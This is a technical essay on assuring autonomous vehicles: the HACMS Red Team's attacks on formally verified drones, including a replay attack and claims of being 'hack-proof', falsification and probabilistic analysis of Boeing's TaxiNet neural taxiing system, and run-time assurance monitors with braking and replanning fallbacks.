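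## What the HACMS Red Team could and could not break

The program's own teams planned the attacks in the Landshark and Little Bird demonstrations. The Red Team's assessments were a harder test, because the team could look for weaknesses wherever the program's rules allowed. Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, led the team and wrote its final report, *The FRACTURE Project* (2017). The security company Assured Information Security did most of the penetration testing, and Oxford University supplied a tool for checking models of software.

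### How the attackers worked

The Red Team knew far more than most real attackers would. According to Cofer and colleagues, it had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. It assessed each vehicle before the researchers modified it, to set a baseline, and again at the end of each phase. The baseline assessment and the assessments after Phases 1 and 2 each lasted six weeks.

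Assured Information Security's testers began with the manuals and the vehicle's normal operation. They then guessed where the designers had run into problems and where deadlines had forced compromises, and looked there first. Next, they took the hardware and software apart, recorded the data passing between components, and wrote a test for each suspected weakness. They typically targeted inputs that the software failed to check, critical functions that required no authentication, and messages that could crash the system or use up its resources.

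Cofer and colleagues describe the testers as "friendly adversaries". The testers gave their findings to the developers, who used them to plan the next phase, except for vulnerabilities that the program ruled out of scope. This was a good way to improve the vehicles, but it means that the developers had hardened the final versions against the same people who tested them.

### From the baselines to Phase 2

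The Red Team found serious vulnerabilities in every original vehicle. The attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it reject its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the aircraft themselves. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, since the manufacturer had probably cared more about keeping the aircraft controllable at all times than about keeping strangers out. The attackers compromised the Little Bird within an hour through configuration and memory faults involving third-party components.

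At the end of Phase 1, the Red Team was asked to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter's operation by radio, without attacking the hardware. After six weeks it had not broken in. This result covers only one vehicle, and Draper Laboratory reports that the end-of-phase assessments as a whole found vulnerabilities, many of which the developers later removed.

Phase 2 gave the attackers a much better starting position, with administrator rights in the Linux partition that let them run any program there. In six weeks, they could not break in by radio, escape the partition, or disrupt the vehicles' operation. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight. The attack destroyed the camera application, but everything the aircraft needed to fly kept working.

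In Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*, Fisher called the result on the helicopter "consistent with the theorem" and added that it was good to check. But the proofs of isolation were incomplete for the seL4 versions on both aircraft, so the six weeks of failed attacks were a substantial part of the evidence that the partitions worked.

### What the final assessment found

In its final assessment, the Red Team found no memory corruption, faults in mathematical operations or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it examined in Phase 3. These were the problems that HACMS had set out to solve. But Draper Laboratory reported that vulnerabilities remained, and traced them to specifications, communications and misuse of the tools.

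Some specifications did not capture what their designers wanted. Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research illustrated how this can happen to Quanta Magazine with a sorting program that is required only to return numbers in increasing order. Given 7, 3 and 5, the program could return 1 and 2 and still meet the specification, which doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

The Red Team made one HACMS aircraft violate its geofence. It also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the model of the vehicle's deceleration was poor. Draper names neither vehicle. The aircraft could be either of the two, since both had geofences by Phase 3. Carnegie Mellon University alone worked with three ground vehicles, so it is unclear whether the crash involved the university's collision monitor.

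Draper classes both cases as specification weaknesses, but they need different repairs. If a geofence has the wrong rule, engineers must write a stronger guarantee. A wrong deceleration figure is a false assumption about the environment, which engineers can correct only by measuring the vehicle. Fisher and colleagues had warned that proved guarantees "may be weaker than needed".

Communications security was a larger gap. HACMS ruled many aspects of it out of scope early in the program. The Red Team found critical vulnerabilities in the final vehicles that corresponded to nearly every critical communications weakness in the baseline ones. Draper Laboratory did not blame the tools, since their developers had never claimed to provide provably secure cryptography. The consequences could still be serious, because an attacker who can impersonate the operator does not need to corrupt memory or escape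 from a partition.

The third problem was that non-experts could not always tell what a tool guaranteed, so they might believe a system was more secure than it was. Draper's final report gives no example, but a user of Ivory could easily assume that a program does the right thing because it passes the type checker.

Draper also warned that a vehicle may remain highly vulnerable unless developers apply the methods to every component that its critical functions depend on. Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that developers need not verify all code. The two views are compatible if isolation works and developers correctly identify the critical components. HACMS largely left out the security of communications, which were critical.

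The aircraft developers' published account omits most of these problems. Cofer and colleagues wrote that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, and they quoted some of Draper's most favourable conclusions but left out the remaining weaknesses. Their statement may be true if it excludes communications and specification errors. But the geofences were new software, so it is hard to see why a geofence violation would not count.

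### The replay attack

Members of the Red Team found a replay attack by hand in an early version of the quadcopter's communication software, while they were preparing to model the software formally. In a replay attack, an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the attacker does not have to read or change the message.

The quadcopter could receive commands from a ground station and from a separate safety controller. O'Halloran's *Verifying Critical Cyber-Physical Systems After Deployment* (2015) modelled these as two streams, each with its own decryption and receiver. The second stream was a copy of the first, so it accepted the same messages, but its receiver did not track which ones the other had already processed. An attacker could therefore record a command sent to one stream and replay it through the other.

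O'Halloran wrote the model in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. It includes an intruder who hears everything the ground station sends and either copies a message into the second stream or ignores it. Oxford's model checker, FDR, then tested whether

behaviours of the system ⊆ behaviours that the specification permits

The specification required that once the vehicle had accepted a message from one stream, it would accept none from the other. FDR exposed the weakness by finding a counterexample in which the vehicle accepted messages from both.

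This specification would also forbid a genuine safety controller from taking over from the ground station, and it would not detect an old message replayed within the same stream. O'Halloran's example used simplified C code, and nobody had verified the translation into CSP, so the method could report attacks that do not exist or miss real ones.

Draper Laboratory reports that the team also reproduced the attack in a model its tool CspGen had extracted from the quadcopter's generated C code. In both cases, the team already knew what to look for. FDR checks a model by exhaustive search, which makes it hard to use for finding unknown attacks in large programs. In its largest reported run, 64 cloud computers took 5 hours to search 1.2 trillion states. Two independent 32-bit numbers alone have 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible combinations. CspGen therefore tracked only a few exact values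 and treated the rest as "unknown". The program Draper describes verifying in full was small, with two threads that make lights blink.

Whether the replay attack broke a proved property depends on what "authenticated" means. If it means only that a message passes the cryptographic check, all three properties from Phase 1 still hold.

| Proved property | Effect of a replayed command |
|---|---|
| The quadcopter is memory safe | None, since the command is an ordinary message |
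| It drops unauthenticated or malformed messages | None, since the command is well formed and passes the check |
| It eventually acts on authenticated, well-formed messages that reach it | The quadcopter satisfies the property by obeying the attacker |

The attack violates the second property if "authenticated" means that the operator is sending the command now. Fisher and colleagues do not define the word in their list, and it is unclear whether the proofs applied to the version with the weakness. Most likely, the proofs were sound but nobody had required freshness, meaning that the vehicle accepts each command only once and only while it is current.

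The claim that Cofer and colleagues use to illustrate Resolute has the same gap. It states that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. A replayed command satisfies this claim because it is unmodified and originally came from the ground station.

### "Hack-proof" and "unhackable"

News reports made much stronger claims about the vehicles' security than the people who built and attacked them did. On 22 May 2014, The Washington Times reported that DARPA had unveiled a "hack-proof drone". AFCEA and Fox News used the same word in their headlines, *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot* and *DARPA unveils hack proof drone*. In all three articles, Fisher claimed only that the software was provably invulnerable to "large classes" of attack. Rockwell Collins likewise claimed security against "many classes of cyber-attack", and Draper Laboratory wrote of resilience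 against "most forms of attack".

The difference matters because "unhackable" also covers attacks nobody has thought to specify. Quanta Magazine called key parts of the Little Bird's computer system "unhackable with existing technology". The same article quoted Jeannette Wing of Microsoft Research, who thought it ridiculous to claim that an entire system had been proved correct down to its circuits.

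One of DARPA's own penetration testing experts also made a strong claim, saying that the Phase 1 quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". That may well have been true, but the attackers had easily hijacked the original quadcopter, which suggests that other UAVs were poorly secured.

### How much a failed attack proves

The quadcopter faced a more public test on 6 August 2021 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The programme of Aerospace Village, the conference's aviation and space section, lists a talk by Darren Cofer called "Steal This Drone". DARPA invited anyone to try, and program manager Ray Richards said that nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Attackers could do whatever they liked with the camera software, and the ground station could restart the camera's virtual machine afterwards.

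The hacking event was too limited to support the claim by Gernot Heiser (2021), whose group had worked on seL4, that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively". DARPA had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, so nobody could test its behaviour in the air. Air Force Magazine called the software "unhackable" without reporting how many people had tried to hack it, how long they had or what they attempted.

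The value of a failed attack depends on how likely the attackers were to succeed if a way in existed. Suppose that an engineer initially sees a 50% chance that a vehicle has an exploitable flaw. If the attackers would find such a flaw nine times out of ten, their failure reduces the chance to:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If they would find it only one time in five, the chance is still about 44%. These numbers are illustrative, but the real tests have the same problem. The baselines showed that the Red Team was good at finding flaws in ordinary software. Flaws that survive a rebuild with formal methods are probably harder to find, so the team's success against the original vehicles is an unreliable guide to its chances against the new ones.

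A flaw can also remain hidden for much longer than six weeks. In July 2026, the seL4 project disclosed a roughly decade-old flaw in switching between guests. The HACMS attackers probably could not have used it to escape their guest, because it required two guests and the quadcopter appears to have had only one.

Testing and proof are most useful together because they tend to catch different errors. In a recent example, developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove their compression program, lean-zip, correct. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that a tester then used Anthropic's Claude model to fuzz the program, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzing found two bugs after 105 million executions, both outside the verified code.

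The HACMS attackers could also question the specifications. Fuzzing can find crashes, but it can detect a wrong geofence rule only if someone has already written down the right one.

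## Neural-network aircraft taxiing: searching for failures in simulation

HACMS engineers could always write a specification, though it was sometimes wrong. In Assured Autonomy, the researchers working on the aircraft problem could specify what the aircraft should do, but not what its neural network should do.

The aircraft problem centred on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline). A conventional, handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft then moves and the camera takes another image, forming a closed loop in which a bad estimate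 changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next image.

### Why the network has no contract

A HACMS-style contract for the network might assume that the image shows the runway ahead and guarantee that the estimated distance is within half a metre of the true one. The assumption is hard to state formally. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied a version of TaxiNet that takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, so each input consists of 216,000 numbers. A condition such as "input < 20" specifies exactly which inputs qualify, but nobody has a formula for which lists of 216,000 numbers are runway images, so "correct on every runway image" has no formal definition. Some genuine runway images may also not contain enough information to determine the aircraft's position.

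Engineers could instead write a contract for the camera and network together. It might require an estimate of about 2 m whenever the aircraft is 2 m from the centreline in daylight. But they would need a formal model of the camera, the light, the weather and the tarmac to prove that the pair meets this contract. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that a contract gives no measure of safety when a component sometimes breaks it. TaxiNet's network breaks any reasonable contract fairly often.

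### The requirement and the scenario

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues at Boeing and the University of California, Berkeley, tested the whole closed loop using falsification, an automated search for a simulated run that violates a stated requirement. Their toolkit, VerifAI, chose the conditions for each run, and the flight simulator X-Plane generated the camera images and calculated the aircraft's motion.

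Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The team wrote it in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when. With d for the distance from the centreline in metres, □ for "at all times from now on" and ◇ for "at some time within", the team used two versions:

□(d ≤ 1.5)

◇[0,10] □(d ≤ 1.5)

The second version gives the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m of the centreline, after which it must stay there until the run ends. The team needed this version because many runs started well away from it.

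VerifAI also gives each run a robustness score. For the first version, the score is 1.5 minus the largest distance during the run. A run whose largest distance is 1.1 m scores 0.4, and one whose largest distance is 4 m scores −2.5. A negative score means a violation. Among successful runs, a lower score means the aircraft came closer to failing, so a search algorithm can use the scores to choose more dangerous conditions for the next run.

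The team described the conditions in Scenic, a programming language for defining a range of possible scenes and how likely each one is.

| Condition | Range in the Scenic program |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm, all times equally likely |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None with probability 2/3; otherwise 25% to 100% of the simulator's maximum |
| Starting distance from the centreline | Up to 8 m on either side |
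| Starting distance along the runway | Up to 2,000 m |
| Starting angle | Up to 30° on either side |

A Scenic program can also rule out implausible combinations, and this one allowed rain only with types of cloud that can produce it. The team chose starting positions from which a well-steered aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds.

Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know where to expect gaps. After reaching their first conclusions, they learned the training details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this second round.

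### The failures and their causes

The team simulated more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs of 30 seconds each. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. With so many runs, chance would move the success rate by only about 1.5 percentage points either way.

To find out which part was at fault, the team repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all these failures. This is an informal compositional argument, in which tests are the evidence that the controller works if its inputs are accurate.

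Plotting the scores against each condition revealed three main problems:

- In the early morning, TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline, which the team attributed to dim light.
- Between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, the aircraft veered off completely, with scores around −30. Another runway crosses there and hides the centreline and edge markings.
- On clear afternoons, performance rose and fell irregularly, even though the images were bright.

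The last of these was the least obvious. Comparing images from different times, the team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether shadows caused the fluctuations, the team fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with shadows switched on and once with them off. The fluctuations disappeared without shadows, which is strong evidence that shadows were the cause. This evidence would have been hard to obtain on a real airfield.

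### Retraining

The team then trained new networks on images generated with Scenic, keeping the training set the same size as before.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the same ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

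Training on random scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the problem at the intersection was harder to fix. Even a network trained with extra scenes from that area typically let the aircraft drift several metres from the centreline there, although the aircraft rarely left the runway. This network also performed worse on the rest of the runway than the two trained on general scenes. Retraining can change a network's behaviour everywhere, whereas a programmer can often correct one branch of an ordinary program without affecting the others.

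Adding failures to an existing training set was even less reliable. The team took the network with an 82% success rate and trained it further on a set enlarged by 20%. Extra general scenes raised the rate to 85%, while scenes that VerifAI had learned to associate with failure left it at 82%. When the extra images all came from the intersection, the rate fell to 73%.

Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. The improvement may also be smaller outside the experiment, because the team tested the new networks on the same runway and the same kinds of scene it had used to train them.

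### What falsification can establish

One failed run shows that the simulated aircraft violates its requirement, but successful runs cannot prove that it never will. If a better version of TaxiNet completed 4,000 random runs without a failure, its failure rate would be below about 3 in 4,000 runs with 95% confidence. That still allows one failure every 11 hours of taxiing.

A failure rate measured in simulation depends on the simulator, the chosen conditions and the sampling method. X-Plane's images may lack the glare, dirt or worn paint that a real camera would record. The Scenic program covered one runway in daylight and deliberately included awkward starts, so 9.1% is not an estimate of how often an aircraft would leave the runway on an ordinary day. With random sampling, the team can estimate a failure rate for the program's own mix of conditions. A search that concentrates on dangerous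 conditions finds failures faster, but the share of its runs that fail is a poor measure of how common failures are.

VerifAI's part in the work used a formal requirement and a formal scenario, but it produced counterexamples and success rates rather than a proof. DARPA's description of the technologies it had tested with Boeing as "capable of provably enhancing system safety" is therefore too strong for that part.

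The program's teams also tried their tools on a small test aircraft. DARPA's account describes monitors and fallback manoeuvres responding to an obstacle and a disturbed camera feed. It doesn't give the number of runs or any measured distances from the centreline, so readers cannot tell from it whether the simulated failure rates carry over to a real aircraft. Boeing (2025) later reported taxi tests in which either the crew or an automatic system carried out digital taxi instructions, and described them as a first step towards trials in a more realistic airport environment. The automatic system may have used quite different technology from the program's.

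### Replacing the network with its error rates

Falsification does not establish how likely a failure is when the aircraft taxis for longer or starts elsewhere. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated such probabilities by replacing the camera and network in the model with a table of measured error rates. This meant they did not have to analyse the network's inner workings.

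They first divided the aircraft's possible positions into five bands across a 16-metre taxiway and its possible headings into three. Then they ran the network on 11,108 images supplied by Boeing and counted how often it chose each band. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
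| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These rates, together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion, form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35° from the centreline.

One route to failure takes only two steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The network gets its position right (probability 0.842) but estimates that it is pointing left (0.304), so the controller turns right. The aircraft is now to the right of the centreline and pointing right. If the network then places it on the centreline (0.339) and again estimates that it is pointing left (0.107), the controller turns right once more and the aircraft exceeds the 35° limit. The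 probability of this sequence is:

0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.009

That is nearly 1% after two decisions. The real figure could be quite different, because the bands are coarse and the motion rules are crude. Păsăreanu and colleagues also found that the failure probabilities fell when a check rejected about 18% of the images as unreliable.

### When errors are not independent

The multiplication above assumes that the network's errors in position and heading are independent of each other, and that the chance of error on each new image depends only on where the aircraft is. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assumed that their images were independent, representative samples and that conditions would not change over time.

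The shadow experiment gives good reason to doubt this, because a shadow that confuses the network in one image will probably still be there in the next. In the two-step example, the second pair of errors has a probability of 0.036. If the cause of the first error persisted and raised that probability to 0.5, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 13%.

Watson and colleagues measured the effect of lighting by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark sets. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the chance of failure over two periods of 20 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

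| Lighting in the two periods | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

Using the pooled figure means assuming that the light can change at random from one step to the next. The figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Separate error rates for each kind of light are a clear improvement, but errors within each kind are still independent in the model, so it doesn't account for a lasting shadow on a bright day.

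Watson and colleagues also found a way to compose these results that resembles a contract. It assumes a condition on the aircraft's likely positions at the start of a period. It guarantees that the probability of failure during the period is at most ε and that, if the aircraft has not failed, the same condition holds at the end. The next period can then rely on the same contract, and over k periods the probability of failure is at most:

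1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright periods and a suitable starting condition, they proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of about 10% over ten periods. If bright and dark periods can follow each other in any order, the smallest ε they reported was 0.306, which gives a limit of 84% after five periods. The composition is then valid but of little practical use. They advised readers to take the probabilities themselves "with a grain of salt" because the models are very simplified.

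### Uncertain error rates and worst-case errors

Measured error rates are uncertain, especially for positions with few images. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but their tool could not get beyond four steps within two hours. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) instead gave each error rate a range and built a "shield", software that blocks any action it cannot show to be safe enough for every rate in the range.

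The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, and that bound falls with every step. If each permitted action is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the guarantee over 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In simulation, the strictest shield based on ranges of possible error rates still let the aircraft fail in 25.5% of 20-step runs, and in another 21.5% it blocked every action. A shield based on single estimates of the error rates failed in 35.5% of runs. The ranges help with the uncertainty of a small sample, but they offer no protection if the real error rates lie outside them, for example because the data lacked some weather conditions.

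In a related method, the network returns a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the taxiing system. The guarantee requires the new images to be exchangeable with those used for calibration, meaning their order carries no information. This condition can fail as soon as the controller takes the aircraft to positions different from those in the calibration data. In Scarbro and Mangal's comparison, this kind of shield reduced failures to 12.5% at its most cautious setting but blocked every action in 85.5% of runs.

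Engineers can avoid the independence assumption by planning for the worst error at every step. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) takes this approach with a taxiing network and X-Plane images. It proves that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway if the network's errors remain within limits that cover 99.68% of the errors in a test set. This comes closest to a HACMS contract, because the rest of the argument relies on a definite guarantee about the network. But the network's errors exceed the limits on about one test image in 310, and the proof does not cover what happens then.

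An attacker can also choose which errors the network makes. In simulations from *GUARDIAN* (2026), small deliberate changes to the camera images steered an aircraft without a safety filter off the runway. Error rates measured on ordinary images do not show how often this would happen.

Other researchers include the network in the proof and replace the camera with a second network that generates runway images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) made these images more faithful but acknowledged that no formal guarantee connects them to the real camera. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still included a taxiing network of this kind among its test problems.

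### Proofs, tests and assumptions

The proofs and tests below come from several versions of the taxiing system, so they do not together form an argument about a single aircraft.

| Question | Proved | Tested or inspected | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Limits on failure in simplified models; safety from one starting point if errors stay within limits | The controller with true positions, on earlier failures | The models capture the aircraft's motion |
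| Components | Nothing about the network's accuracy on real images | More than 4,000 simulated runs; 11,108 labelled images | The images are representative and, in the Markov chains, successive errors are independent |
| Platform | Nothing | A small test aircraft | Images and steering commands arrive intact and on time |
| Build | Nothing | The same test aircraft | X-Plane's images and motion resemble the real ones |
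| Environment | Nothing | One runway in daylight, with varied cloud and rain | Future conditions resemble those in the tests |

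## Run-time assurance: guarding a neural network with monitors and a fallback

If nobody can prove that a neural network reads runway images correctly, engineers can try to make its mistakes harmless. HACMS did this on the quadcopter by using seL4 to confine the unverified camera software. Confinement is not enough for a taxiing network, because the network must be allowed to influence the steering. Another component has to check the network's effect on the aircraft, as the geofence did on the Little Bird.

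In run-time assurance, monitors hand control from an untrusted component to a simpler trusted one. Darren Cofer, who had worked on the HACMS aircraft, and colleagues at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, applied this design to two Boeing neural networks. One steered a taxiing aircraft and the other planned routes around air traffic.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program supported both projects. According to the Collins team's page on the Assured Autonomy website, the program partly funded the taxiing work. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) listed collision avoidance as the program's Phase 2 challenge problem. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) acknowledged DARPA's funding for the avoidance network.

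### A standard for functions nobody can fully verify

Developers of airborne software normally follow the DO-178C standard, deriving tests from the requirements and then measuring how much of the code those tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may perform a function that the requirements don't call for. This measure is of little use for a neural network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, pointed out that tests can easily reach 100% coverage of a network and still miss unintended behaviour. Engineers also cannot trace a network's individual neurons or lines of code back to a requirement.

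Collins therefore followed ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 ASTM International standard for safely bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", in this case the neural network. Monitors check for unsafe behaviour, and switching logic moves the aircraft to a safe alternative when they detect it.

According to Cofer, the goal was for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept that, with such an architecture, developers could change the complex function without recertifying the vehicle. That would be especially useful for neural networks, because a safety argument that didn't rely on the network's accuracy would still hold after retraining. NASA and the FAA also commissioned research into the idea, including *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, which applied it to the flight and propulsion controls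 of a notional vertical take-off aircraft.

Cofer distinguished monitors by what they observe:

| Observed | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|
| The network's inputs | Conditions in which the network is known to perform poorly |
| Its internal state | Patterns of activity linked to poor performance or low confidence |
| Its outputs | Estimates that break a limit or are inconsistent |
| The state of the aircraft | Violations of a safety requirement, such as leaving a geofence |

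A monitor of the aircraft's state does not depend on how the network works, so it is the closest match to the HACMS approach. But Cofer asked whether engineers can define monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. If they can't, the architecture only moves the verification problem to another component.

### The taxiing system

Collins surrounded Boeing's taxiing network with four monitors:

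| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Calculates the distance from the centreline by adding up measured velocity over time | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline from edges and patterns in the image | Replaces GPS when GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Calculates the distance from measured acceleration | Used when GPS and vision are both unavailable |
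| Network confidence | Judges whether the image resembles the training data | Helps decide when the aircraft can recover from an intervention |

The order of preference reflects how errors grow. A constant sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s makes the GPS estimate wrong by 1 m after 10 seconds. An acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² makes the inertial estimate wrong by 2.5 m over the same period, and this error grows with the square of time.

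The monitor selector continually chose the estimate with the highest confidence. The contingency manager then issued one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It could use the predicted stopping position as well as the current one, so it could intervene before the aircraft reached the edge of the runway. The fallback was to brake. Halting unnecessarily on a runway is undesirable, so SLOW gave the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty.

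Collins modelled the architecture in AADL and used AGREE to verify the contracts between its components. Collins generated the monitor selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that both were correct. It then used Resolute to assemble the assurance case, which combined these proofs with arguments about the monitors' diversity.

The proof of the selector does not show that the monitors report their confidence accurately. Suppose GPS reports an uncertainty of 0.5 m and vision reports 0.8 m. The selector correctly chooses GPS, even if a fault has put the GPS position off by 3 m. Cofer described the position monitors as using traditional "verified (or verifiable)" algorithms, which is a weaker claim than saying that each one has been proved correct. The network-confidence monitor's task is even less exact, because whether an input resembles the training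 data is a statistical judgement.

Collins tested the system with deliberately poorly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These were good tests of whether the architecture could tolerate a bad network, but Cofer presented them as individual examples, without a failure rate or a number of runs.

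### When a correct fallback starts too late

The argument for run-time assurance does not require the network to be right, but it does require three other things. The monitor must be able to detect the danger, it must do so early enough, and the fallback must be safe from every state in which it can take over. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the aircraft safe, and let τ be the longest delay before it has control. The monitor must switch while

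every state the aircraft can reach within τ ∈ R

This condition links the two contracts. The fallback assumes that it takes over in R, and the monitor has to guarantee this.

As an illustration, suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline. It is moving at 10 m/s and has drifted onto a course 10° away from the runway's direction. The fallback brakes at 2 m/s² without changing course. Stopping takes 25 m, which carries the aircraft another 4.3 m sideways, so braking must start within about 3.7 m of the centreline. A monitor that raises the alarm at 2 m seems to leave a comfortable margin, but the result depends on the delay:

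| Speed | Delay between alarm and braking | Final distance from centreline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 7.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 8.9 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.5 s | 4.4 m |

At 10 m/s, the longest acceptable delay is 0.96 seconds. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the aircraft leaves the permitted area even though the brakes work as specified. If the monitor underestimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline by 1 m, the acceptable delay falls to 0.38 seconds. At 5 m/s with an accurate monitor, it rises to about 5.7 seconds, which is why SLOW is a useful command.

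Like Carnegie Mellon's collision monitor, the calculation also depends on the assumed braking strength. Collins gave its monitors braking profiles, which would have to match the actual runway surface.

### When the monitor shares the camera

The computer-vision monitor used a conventional algorithm, but it still relied on camera images. Dirt on the lens or an intersection that hides the centreline could mislead both the monitor and the network. If each makes a dangerous error on one image in 100 and the errors are independent, both fail on one image in 10,000. If the same glare causes all the errors, both fail on one image in 100, and the monitor adds no protection.

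A visual error could spread further, because the vision monitor corrected the GPS position and the inertial monitor started from the best GPS or vision estimate. Three monitors could therefore agree because they shared the same error. GPS is a useful independent check as long as the vision monitor doesn't correct it using a bad image, but false signals can make its position wrong, as they did on the Landshark.

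Some camera failures are easy to recognise. According to DARPA, for example, the small test aircraft stopped when its camera feed was disturbed and waited until it could safely continue. A misleading shadow in a sharp image is harder to recognise because the image may look normal.

Păsăreanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed deriving the monitor's condition from the requirement on the whole system. The analysis determines what conditions the network's outputs must meet to keep the system safe, and a monitor checks those conditions during operation. This gives a better reason for choosing a particular check, but a monitor that checks only the outputs may still accept an estimate that is plausible but wrong.

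### Avoiding another aircraft

An aircraft in the air cannot halt, so the collision-avoidance system needed a fallback that could plan a manoeuvre. It worked in five steps:

1. The system received the other aircraft's position by ADS-B, a radio broadcast of position and velocity, and an alert requested a plan.
2. Boeing's neural network and a backup planner each produced an avoidance route.
3. Run-time assurance software predicted the path of the other aircraft, known as the intruder, and the path its own aircraft would follow under each plan.
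4. It assessed whether each plan would keep the aircraft "well clear" of the intruder.
5. A plan selector chose between the routes and sent its choice to the software that directed the aircraft.

Checking a complete route before the aircraft flies it gives the fallback more time than waiting for a dangerous movement. But the check depends on the accuracy of its predictions. If an intruder flying at 60 m/s turns by 10° just after the check, it will be more than 1 km to the side of its predicted path 100 seconds later. The system can plan again if it detects the change while a safe route still exists.

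Osipychev and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simplified two-dimensional simulator. Training took about a million encounters, or three years of simulated time. They deducted 100 points for coming within 1 km of the intruder and awarded 100 for avoiding it and returning to the original route. To allow for differences between the simulator and a real aircraft, Boeing limited turns to 3° per second, although its Cessna 208 Caravan could turn at 5°.

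The network's route had 20 waypoints spaced 20 seconds apart, and the software could calculate it in less than 60 milliseconds. Sending waypoints to the existing autopilot, which could correct small deviations, worked better than letting the network control the aircraft directly.

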